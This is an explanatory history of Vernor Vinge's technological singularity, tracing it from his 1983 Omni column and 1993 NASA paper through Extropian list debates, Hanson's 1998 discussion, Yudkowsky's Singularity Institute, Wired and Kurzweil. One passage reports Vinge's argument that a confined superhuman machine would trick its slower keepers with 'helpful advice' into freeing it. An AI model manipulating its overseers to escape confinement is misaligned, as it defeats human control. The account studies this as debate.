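# How Vernor Vinge's idea of the singularity spread through transhumanist and futurist circles

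## What did Vinge mean by the singularity, and how did the idea first reach readers?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*, he was a professor at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time. He gave "singularity" its present meaning in discussions of technology: the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Progress would then be driven by minds that people may not be able to understand. Transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond human limits of body, mind and lifespan, were among the first to adopt the idea. It spread from them to magazines, conferences and general use.

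In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a graphed equation goes to infinity and stops giving meaningful results; The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* adds that physicists' models put such a point at the centre of a black hole. Vinge used the comparison to claim that people living before the singularity cannot foresee or understand the world after it. This unknowability claim differs from the "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 name for a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. A person could accept either idea and reject the other, because a runaway might lead somewhere predictable, and a single superhuman mind might baffle everyone without ever building a better one.

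### The panel, the column and the novels

Vinge explored the theme in fiction long before he called it the singularity. His story "Bookworm, Run!", which *Analog* published in March 1966, is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence is raised to a human level. When he tried to sell a story about a superintelligent human, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with a note saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. An author cannot convincingly portray a mind far cleverer than his own. Vinge's claim that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable extends this difficulty from one character to a whole civilisation.

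In *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with *Reason*, Vinge said he first used the word "singularity" on a panel at the 1982 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He had given the magazine *Locus* much the same account in 2001, in a passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. He said it had occurred to him on the panel that if anyone ever built a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be different, and that the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans. Both accounts are Vinge's own, given some two decades after the event. The dictionary's earliest written citation is a column by Vinge in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, and its editors are still looking for an older one.

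The column was about 900 words long by Vinge's count, and he called it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his website. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point that nobody could see past, which he compared to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained, as a writer, that this prospect made it impossible to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, so an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

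He worked around the problem in his novels. He told *Reason* that in *The Peace War* (1984) the singularity is present "but far offstage". The characters of *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) use a stasis field to travel into the far future and find that an evolving humanity has left Earth behind. For *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) he invented a galaxy whose physical laws vary by region, so superhuman minds can exist only in its outer parts and people elsewhere can still have human-scale adventures.

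Other writers soon picked up the term and began to use it more loosely. In a 1989 *Analog* story by Marc Stiegler, a character describes Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up will overwhelm people, and credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge". Vinge had instead defined it by the arrival of a superior mind. By spring 1994, a writer in *Science Fiction Eye* had joked about the singularity as an illness whose sufferers found microelectronics and genetic engineering obsolete. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction includes both passages.

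### The argument of the 1993 essay

Vinge set the idea out in full at VISION-21, a symposium held on 30–31 March 1993 at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at Lewis had started the series to discuss far-term concepts that everyday NASA work left little room for. Vinge spoke on the first day as one of four keynote speakers, alongside the roboticist Hans Moravec, the Mars researcher Carol Stoker and the virtual-reality pioneer Myron Krueger. NASA printed his text, and people often call it Vinge's NASA paper, but the views were his own.

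Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, opened with a forecast: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The human era, he continued, would end soon afterwards. He saw four possible routes:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
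- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA, because it would use computers to raise human intelligence instead of building a separate artificial mind. He thought this was very likely the easier route, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. The number of routes also gave him confidence, since if one failed, the others would still be open.

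Vinge based the date mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To keep his own forecast from moving forward as time passed, Vinge named specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Thirty years from the talk was March 2023, but this range extends to 2030.

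He then gave two reasons why progress would speed up. The first was an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which works through trials in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such trials much faster again would be as far from humans as humans are from the lower animals. The second reason was that progress would include creating still more intelligent entities, each in less time than the last. He called this "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

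Geoffrey Landis, who moderated the closing panel, asked Vinge whether anyone can design something cleverer than himself. According to the transcript in NASA's proceedings, Vinge said no, if "design" means understanding the product as well as one understands a cabinet one has built. But he said programmers could set their existing tools to produce partial solutions, keep whatever worked and do more of it. He added that parents also make minds they largely do not understand. The reply fills a gap in the essay by showing that making something cleverer than oneself is not contradictory, though it doesn't show how soon anyone would manage it.

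Vinge acknowledged that the singularity might never happen. He cited Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine minds, and a 1992 workshop at the company Thinking Machines where participants disagreed about how much computing power the brain has. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, which could leave the hardware short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work, and nothing would ever "wake up".

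If the singularity was possible, however, he did not think anyone could stop it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The only ban he mentioned was fictional, from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He did not examine real cases of governments restraining a weapon or a line of research, or ask whether rivals could check on one another. His claim that the singularity was inevitable therefore rests on an argument about incentives, with little evidence to support it.

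The same reasoning led him to reject the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's proposal that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of his own time, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge thought that building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted model, and competition would favour the unrestricted one.

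Vinge thought the outcome could be "pretty bad". The human race might become physically extinct, and he did not think this was necessarily the most frightening possibility. He pointed to how people treat animals. A world run by superhuman minds would still have uses for human-level ones. Some of these might only process signals, while others might be very like humans but so single-minded that today they would be put in a mental hospital. He had hoped that IA would be safer, but after reviewing the proposals he concluded only that they might give people more options, since amplifying individuals could create "a rather sinister elite" who still had their ancestors' competitive instincts.

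In notes he added to *Technological Singularity* in 2003, Vinge (2013) distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. He thought a hard takeoff would be very hard to plan for, especially if it came out of an arms race between two states. He also wrote that the strongest argument against the singularity, which the 1993 text had missed, was that engineers might have ample hardware and still fail to organise the parts into anything superhuman.

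The essay is also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the claim that the world after the singularity is unknowable. Vinge wrote that at the singularity "our models must be discarded", yet he went on to guess at what would follow. He separated weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind different in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would probably not arrive at any human insight. He believed that thinking about the strong form would give the best guesses about the later world, for instance that minds would merge and copy parts of themselves. How literally to take "unknowable" was one of the questions left open for the 1998 debate that Robin Hanson edited as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

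### Von Neumann and Good

Vinge acknowledged that he was not the first to use the word in connection with technological progress. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge commented that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would merely get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

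Good came much closer. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Good argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Vinge criticized Good for describing this explosion without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

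Vinge told Reason that he did not find Good's 1965 paper until "probably the 1990s", and that it contains "almost exactly the notion of the Technological Singularity" without the name. If his memory is right, he reached the idea independently of the paper. He had met some of Good's thinking earlier, though. In the source notes to his 1993 essay, he wrote that he clearly recalled hearing in the 1960s of Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that one should treat one's inferiors as one would wish one's superiors to treat oneself. When he reread the paper in 2003, he found that Good had also proposed chess teams of humans and computers, as Vinge had done in his own essay.

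Good had the idea of a runaway before Vinge did. Vinge made superhuman intelligence the defining event, however it arose, including through people and networks, and linked it to the claim that nobody could predict what would come after it.

### Copies, reprints and translations

The essay reached more readers than conference proceedings usually do, partly because Stewart Brand had read Vinge's fiction. Brand, who guest-edited the winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, wrote that the singularity had haunted him since he read *Marooned in Realtime*. In his introduction to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), he says he asked for a piece on the subject and learned that Vinge had just presented one at VISION-21. Vinge revised it for the magazine. He cut the abstract, which said that the means to create superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era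 would then end, but he kept the range of 2005 to 2030.

Moravec put a copy of this magazine version of *Technological Singularity* (1993) on his site at Carnegie Mellon University. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published a lightly revised full-length version on his own site as *What is the Singularity?* (1993). Jan Kučera translated the full-length version into Czech as *Singularita* (1998). On his website, Vinge also listed Belorussian and Punjabi translations, which he had only heard about. Their addresses belong to a web-hosting site and a discount-code site, so they are weak evidence that people read the essay in those languages.

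Vinge encouraged copying, but under two different sets of terms. The notice on his own page allows "verbatim copying/translation and distribution" of the whole article in any medium. The magazine text also requires the article to be copied whole, but limits copying to "noncommercial purposes". Kučera's translation of the longer text includes the same noncommercial wording.

| Copy | Text | Copying notice at the head |
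|---|---|---|
| NASA proceedings, 1993 | Original | None |
| Vinge's own page | Original | Any medium, translation included |
| *Whole Earth Review*, winter 1993 | Revised for the magazine | Noncommercial |
| Moravec's site | Revised for the magazine | Noncommercial |
| Czech translation, 1998 | Revised, full length | Noncommercial |
| Kurzweil's site | Revised, full length | None |

Vinge's 2003 notes probably also began as magazine work. Charlie Stross (2002) reported in a mailing-list post that *Whole Earth* was planning an issue on the singularity for the following spring and had invited Vinge to contribute. In 2013, Max More and Natasha Vita-More reprinted the annotated essay in *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology of the movement's classic and contemporary texts. Their credit line cites the VISION-21 paper, but the wording is from the *Whole Earth Review* version.

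## How did the Extropians take up the idea, and how did Vinge answer them?

In the 1990s the Extropians, a largely Californian circle of transhumanists with libertarian leanings, debated Vinge's idea more closely than any other group. Their leader, Max More, later co-edited *The Transhumanist Reader*. Their name comes from "extropy", which More's collaborator T. O. Morrow coined in January 1988 as a counterpart to entropy, a measure of disorder. Morrow told the group's email list that he had wanted a word for movement towards greater information. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines extropy as a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement", and Extropians as people who seek to increase it. According to Reboil's *Extropy*, More edited 17 issues of a magazine of that name between 1988 and 1996. He and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in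 1990. The institute organised conferences and hosted the email list, according to *The Subculture*.

The group was small. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the list, including programmers, philosophy graduates and scientists. They wanted to live indefinitely, travel into space and copy their minds into computers, which they called uploading. Many had come to the group through cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. More told McClellan that people would take better care of the oceans and the air if somebody owned them. McClellan did not mention Vinge or the singularity, so the idea was probably not yet what outsiders noticed about the group.

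Members already knew the word, however. More (2001) posted a new edition of a lexicon he had first compiled almost ten years earlier, mostly from terms in *Extropy*. He defined the singularity as a point or short period when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", so that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it. He credited this to "Vernor Vinge, 1986", the year of *Marooned in Realtime*. The definition keeps Vinge's claim that what lies beyond the singularity is unknowable, but it emphasises acceleration, whereas Vinge had emphasised the arrival of a superhuman mind.

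According to the *Lexicon of Terms*, a longer glossary that overlaps with More's, Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes the concept of a singularity. LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, also credits Plus, whom McClellan listed among the notable Extropians. Plus may well have first used the word in *Extropy*, but neither glossary names an issue, and More had not added it to his lexicon by 2001.

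### The 1996 exchange

In late November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the list's most ardent advocate of the singularity, proposed that members write a pamphlet introducing it to outsiders. Hal Finney, another member, quoted the plan in his reply of 30 November. Yudkowsky expected the "Singularity meme" to spread faster than Extropian culture because it was smaller and easier to remember. His working title was "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". He meant the end of history to catch readers' attention, the date to make the matter urgent, and the last clause to distinguish the title from doomsday warnings and religious prophecy.

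Finney found the broad outline plausible but doubted the timetable. He wrote that researchers had been predicting breakthroughs in AI since the 1950s with almost no progress, and that it was very hard to build a nanotechnological assembler without already having one. He also reminded Yudkowsky that members disagreed about what "singularity" meant. Some took it to mean a literally infinite rate of progress, while others meant a horizon in history beyond which earlier people could not comprehend what happens. Finney thought humanity was arguably already in the middle of a singularity of the second kind, since people from a few thousand years ago would find most modern activities incomprehensible. He added that in *Marooned in Realtime* the change consisted largely of people joining into a group mind, whereas Extropians usually pictured enhanced individuals.

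Finney believed that Vinge had invented the term in that novel. Yudkowsky answered that he had first seen it in Vinge's note to the reprinted story "Bookworm, Run!". Damien Sullivan quoted this answer on 1 December, posting under a name adapted from a character in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the word "Extropian" out of the pamphlet unless it was necessary, writing that "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". He wanted to reach a majority of the human race as soon as possible. Sullivan replied that some members might find the strong concept of the singularity more cultish than Extropianism in general. He also questioned whether the world after a singularity had to be incomprehensible, since Vinge had set stories in such a world with human heroes who seemed more or less unenhanced.

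### Hanson's discussion of 1998

Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, thought such conversations ranged too widely for anyone to examine one version of the idea critically, so he invited 34 people, himself included, to comment on Vinge's version alone. Thirteen wrote commentaries, and Vinge replied to each. Most of the 13 were science fiction writers or people from transhumanist circles, and few worked in AI. I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec and Eric Drexler were invited but did not contribute commentaries. The Extropians list also hosted an open debate from 6 to 20 September 1998.

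Vinge began his replies by reducing his position to two points. He said that superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He left out the date range, the exponential runaway and the end of the human era, which were all in his 1993 essay.

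The philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked for a clearer definition. He found three separate claims in Vinge's writing: that progress would become extremely fast, which Bostrom called verticality; that someone would create superintelligence; and that nobody could predict what followed. Bostrom asked whether, if superintelligence arrived and progress shot upwards but people had foreseen the results quite well, that would be a singularity Vinge had misdescribed or no singularity at all. Vinge replied that verticality was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Together with the two points, this reply answers much of the question. Superintelligence is the defining event, the speed of change is not part of the definition, and unpredictability has become a matter of degree.

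Peter McCluskey wrote that the mathematical associations of the name "singularity" encouraged apocalyptic thinking, and he proposed "the transcendence" instead. Vinge agreed that the name's greatest weakness was its suggestion that something goes infinite, "which I certainly did not mean". He liked McCluskey's alternative, though he noted that people sometimes associate transcendence with religion.

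Vinge denied that his own version of the singularity involved infinity, but other people on the list did have infinity in mind. Hanson posted a passage in which Yudkowsky imagined computers taking over the work of making computers faster. They double their speed in two years. Because they now think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, their speed is infinite. Hanson objected that the human population had tripled since 1930, yet the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the passage as an illustration of feedback, not as a plausible forecast.

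### How fast, and how big a jump?

In his own commentary, Hanson attacked the idea that smarter minds would keep speeding up progress. An engineer who makes himself 1 per cent smarter can explode to infinite intelligence only if the next 1 per cent is no harder to gain. Hanson thought it usually would be harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more capable, but the regular doubling of computing power known as Moore's law had not sped up, because the design work had become harder too. Faster calculation makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises world output once, but Hanson saw no reason for output to keep growing faster afterwards.

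In his reply to Bostrom, Vinge made his main argument about speed. He said people were building devices that could run simulations faster than their own brains could, and that the resulting speedup might look vertical compared with the human era. Hanson answered on the list that processors had become enormously faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney defended Vinge by suggesting that computers might add little until their total power rivalled that of all human brains, and a great deal after that. Hanson replied that even then, at present rates, the doubling time might be about two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. It would still be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Vinge answered this objection less fully than any other. Faster simulation may well speed up some research, but he did not show why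 the gains would keep compounding as the problems got harder.

More had a related doubt. He was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he did not expect superintelligence to follow quickly. He pointed out that human-level minds already exist and that cognitive scientists have not managed to make them smarter. He also rejected the idea that everything would change within hours or weeks, because a superintelligence would need money, the results of slow experiments, and the cooperation of people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. More expected a "Surge" instead of a singularity.

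Vinge said that most people he met had the opposite doubt, finding human-level machines harder to believe in than the step beyond them. He devoted much of his reply to their case, imagining an analyst in 2050 explaining why none of it had happened. He called the explanation "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, software effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount of effectiveness, and very large software projects keep failing. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, but he suggested a way to judge it. If programmers kept to deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological approaches for very powerful hardware, the singularity was likely on its way.

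Vinge still expected the transition to be extremely fast, and he referred More to his earlier reply for his reasons. A soft takeoff, he wrote, "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one". He did not directly answer More's point about money and institutions. He came closest in his reply to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who had argued that any group that passed through the singularity would still depend on everyone else for power and protection. Vinge thought it plausible that such beings would soon have their own infrastructure, in which case the slowness of human organisations might not hold them back for long.

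### Is "unknowable" a reason to stop thinking?

Vinge remarked that critics had usually doubted whether anyone could make human-equivalent minds, but these commentators most often attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He had compared humans trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson thought the comparison failed because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have general language and sciences of mind, he argued, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of more capable minds. He added that groups of people understand things that no single member does. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee, as it always had, with no point beyond which it was unknowable.

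Others gave examples of what people might predict. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have the values its creators gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and that it would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He accepted that people might never grasp what posthuman life felt like, but thought they could still predict much of what posthumans would do. He also pointed out that if the singularity were strictly unpredictable, nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted that relativity and the theory of computation limit what any machine can do, however intelligent. Finney observed on the list that even butterflies predict humans well enough to avoid them.

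Hanson also complained that "unknowable" had become a mental block for many smart people, and that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He described a creature that people can more or less imagine, whose conscious self is no deeper than a human's but which draws on vast unconscious processing and so seems to have extraordinarily good intuition. He firmly defended only a "mild form" of the claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than in the past. He did not scold his fans, but he wrote that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that in a soft takeoff "it is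 a matter of life and death that we do so". He attached a speculation he had written in 1996, in which posthuman minds merge, divide and share knowledge much as bacteria exchange genes, so that the losers of a contest survive as part of later solutions.

Hanson largely won this exchange. He had already accepted that new kinds of minds might make the future somewhat harder to predict, and that mild claim gives nobody a reason to stop trying to predict it.

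### The comparison with religion

Max More wrote that the singularity combined excitement about technology with the hopes of Christian apocalyptic belief, and that its great appeal made critical examination necessary. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a book on the subject, regretted that the expected dates fell so close to those of religious prophecy. He asked whether the idea was a cargo cult, a mistaken trust that machines would bring salvation.

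Broderick also drew on the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, who had distinguished three meanings of "singularity": a point where the curve of progress begins to level off, a horizon beyond which people cannot predict, and a "Transcension" in which humans become something else. Sandberg considered the third meaning the most dangerous because people tend to see the Transcension as destiny and feel helpless. They then end the discussion by saying that nothing can be predicted, much as believers appeal to the will of God.

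Vinge answered that the horizon was part of what he had wanted to convey. The novelist David Brin had placed the singularity in a long tradition of hopes for transcendence. Vinge wrote to Brin that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". He thought any thinker who denied having such a bias was deceiving himself. This concedes the psychological half of the objection but doesn't affect whether the forecast is correct, since a person may have religious reasons for believing something that is true.

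Yudkowsky's commentary came closest to a declaration of faith. He wrote that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity, that it happens to every civilisation that does not destroy itself first, and that it would be good. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this and took that as a reason for caution. He warned that followers of many of the most successful ideologies have been told that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not it was. He allowed that sometimes both are true, and advised people to compare their scenarios with events as those events unfolded. Vinge himself had argued in 1993 that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible, but he also feared that it might end very badly.

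### Vinge's odds and Hanson's surrender

On 15 September Vinge wrote a post for the list, which Hanson forwarded the next day. He repeated his two points and added that they did not restrict what the posthuman world would be like. He then ranked the possibilities as if he were betting, though he called it "really foolish" to do so:

1. A very hard takeoff, arising from computing spread across many small, connected processes.
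2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", in which people and their machines together form a larger organism.

Of these, Vinge expected a gentle takeoff only for Metaman, so he rated the kind of transition he hoped for as less likely than nothing happening at all. He recalled that an audience member at the 1982 AI conference had said this version had taken place centuries ago.

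Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to keep a discussion focused, and now concluded that Vinge meant little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing and speed but did not make them part of the concept and was unwilling to defend them. This criticism is fair to the two points, which offer little to test because they set no speed and no date beyond "another few years". It is less fair to Vinge's replies as a whole, because besides the change in programming methods, he had told Sandberg that lasting technological unemployment would be a sign that the singularity was developing.

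Vinge was only part of the reason the debate drifted. Hanson had complained some days earlier that many participants preferred to discuss their own versions of the singularity. Yudkowsky made the same point in a parody of the King James Bible, in which a mathematician, a nanotechnologist and an economist each see the singularity in terms of their own field.

### From the Extropians list to the Singularity Institute

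Yudkowsky saw the singularity as something to build. He had written in an earlier ending to his commentary that he learned how he would spend the rest of his life when he read *True Names*, the title of both a Vinge novella and the collection that reprinted "Bookworm, Run!". During the September debate, he told the list he thought he could produce a machine with superhuman scientific abilities within five years if he had computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project.

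Seven months later Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced a separate mailing list for Singularitarians who wanted to bring the singularity about "as fast as possible". He described the Extropians list as its original parent, "as much as anything". People had complained that the older list had too little practical discussion, too few members with resources and too many poor posts. Yudkowsky would admit members by application, and he was willing to relax the standard of dedication for any interested millionaire. He sent back to the Extropians any questions about ethics or whether a future was desirable in principle. This left little room on the new list for the doubt that Vinge had raised about his commentary.

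He also changed the meaning of Plus's word, "Singularitarian", which had covered anyone who advocated the idea that a singularity would come. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) noted that this earlier definition was not his, and applied the word to someone who believes that "technologically creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable" and works towards it. This restored the event by which Vinge had defined the singularity, although Yudkowsky also let people use the name if they understood the singularity as drastic change through faster technological progress. He excluded anyone who wanted a singularity only for themselves. In the 2001 revision, he wrote that he had once been sure that a superintelligence would be highly ethical, and that its ethics would amount to kindness and love as people know them. He still thought the first belief was probably true, but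 he called the second unknown.

In the same text he hoped that activity would pick up "with the creation of the Singularity Institute". He co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its Singularity Summits brought the word to far more people than the Extropians list had.

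## How did Wired, the Singularity Summits and Singularity University carry the word to a wider public?

Before the first Singularity Summit in 2006, Vinge had explained his idea to the much larger audiences of *Wired* and the *New York Times*.

### Wired and the New York Times

*Wired*, a San Francisco magazine about digital technology, published *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Vinge by its executive editor, Kevin Kelly, in June 1995. Kelly had edited *Whole Earth Review* in the 1980s, before it printed Vinge's essay. The interview presented Vinge mainly as the author of *True Names*, the 1981 novella in which people meet under false identities in a computer-generated world. Many early internet users said the novella had shaped their ideas about how to govern the network.

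Kelly described a singularity as the point where a mathematical function goes infinite, and asked what that meant for culture. Vinge replied that there were many apocalyptic visions but his was "very narrow". He said that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, they would soon make, directly or indirectly, machines smarter than any human. "That's the end of the human era," he said. He called it a singularity because things were "completely unknowable beyond that point".

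In *Wired*, Vinge presented a simpler idea than in his 1993 essay, defining the singularity by machines alone and leaving out intelligence amplification. He was also less exact about the date. He said the singularity would happen within 50 years if he was right, and that if he was wrong, 50 years would probably be long enough to show in detail why it couldn't happen. That moved his outer limit from 2030 to 2045.

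When Kelly asked for evidence that a singularity was coming, Vinge turned to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no other intelligent life. Other civilisations might have destroyed themselves, or they might have become too strange for anyone to interact with. He increasingly favoured the second explanation because he could see humans "becoming weird" too. This makes the singularity at most one possible explanation for the silence, which is not evidence that one is coming.

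Vinge told Kelly that his dream was "to be a whole lot smarter and live forever", which is close to the transhumanist programme. But he immediately added that anyone who lived forever would have to keep growing to avoid repeating themselves, and that a mind a billion times larger might have as little in common with its original as an adult has with a zygote. He compared the self to a thimble of dye poured into a bathtub, then a swimming pool and finally the Atlantic.

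*A Scientist's Art*, a *New York Times* profile of Vinge (Hafner, 2001), reported that he considered the singularity probable if not inevitable, and most likely between 2020 and 2040. He jokingly called the subject "my usual shtick". He saw no evidence of progress towards a robot child like the one in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.*, but said that if anyone ever built one, something far better than human might follow in "maybe 36 hours".

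Hafner also described Vinge's work for large companies, an audience that the Extropians had not reached. Vinge was one of several science fiction writers who worked on scenarios for such companies with Global Business Network, a corporate planning firm. Its co-founder Lawrence Wilkinson said Vinge had helped turn around at least two well-known technology companies. Wilkinson did not name them, and his firm sold this kind of advice. On the day the profile appeared, a reader copied it to the Extropians list so that members would not have to register on the newspaper's website.

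Vinge also spoke to computing professionals. At a conference of USENIX, an association for computer systems researchers and engineers, he introduced the singularity as "the scenario I've been peddling for a long time" (Vinge 2005, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*).

### Kurzweil's version

Later that year Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, which made him the idea's best-known advocate. The economist John Quiggin reviewed the book at the time and reposted his review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). In it, he credits Vinge with popularising the singularity in the 1980s and 1990s, and Kurzweil with doing so later.

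According to Quiggin, Kurzweil argued that computing power would keep growing exponentially until machines matched and then far surpassed the human mind. Sceptics pointed out that, on existing trends, transistors would be smaller than atoms within about 15 years. Kurzweil answered that engineers had already replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, and separate transistors with integrated circuits, and would find another way of computing when they needed one. He also forecast revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Tiny robots in the bloodstream would extend lives, and people would eventually become immortal by uploading themselves into computers.

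He put the date at 2045, and expanding.mind's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, an online summary of his later book of that name, gives roughly the same date. The summary describes AI as an extension of people, not a rival, and the singularity as the point at which the two merge.

Vinge had treated rapid progress as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence, but Kurzweil made the acceleration itself the main evidence for the singularity. This made the case easy to show on a graph but also easier to attack. Quiggin accepted that computing had advanced very quickly but thought progress elsewhere had nearly stalled. He noted that Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and that his review copy had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. Advocates could reply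 that slow cars would not matter once people could send their uploaded minds at the speed of light. But they would be assuming that uploading will arrive, which is one of the things the trends were supposed to prove.

### The IEEE Spectrum report

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, published a special report on the singularity. According to Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008), the editors mostly chose contributors who had neither embraced nor rejected the idea in public. They treated superintelligent machines, machine consciousness and uploading (the transfer of human minds into computers) as parts of one subject, although Vinge's definition does not depend on uploading. In the introduction, "Waiting for the Rapture", the editor Glenn Zorpette called it wishful thinking to believe that people alive today could escape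 death by uploading. Richard Jones argued that tiny robots able to fix every bodily flaw would violate the laws of physics. Robin Hanson wrote on the economics of cheap human-level machines.

Vinge answered the sceptics in an essay, "Signs of the Singularity". Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* lists the five scenarios he thought could happen by 2030. Four match the routes in his 1993 essay. In the fifth, which he called Digital Gaia, the world's embedded microprocessors form a network effective enough to count as a superhuman being. Gizmodo's writer liked Vinge's essay best, but defined the singularity as the moment society becomes incomprehensible to people from the past. This is the historical horizon that Finney had described on the Extropians list, and it doesn't require a superhuman mind.

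The report's sharpest attack came from Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt Technical University. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, took the singularity to be the idea of exponential technological growth taken to its logical conclusion, and denied that technological progress was accelerating at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, had lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the growth of information technology. He attributed the steep rise in productivity from about 1750 to the spread of capitalism, and thought it a mistake to equate new markets and a finer division of labour with technological progress.

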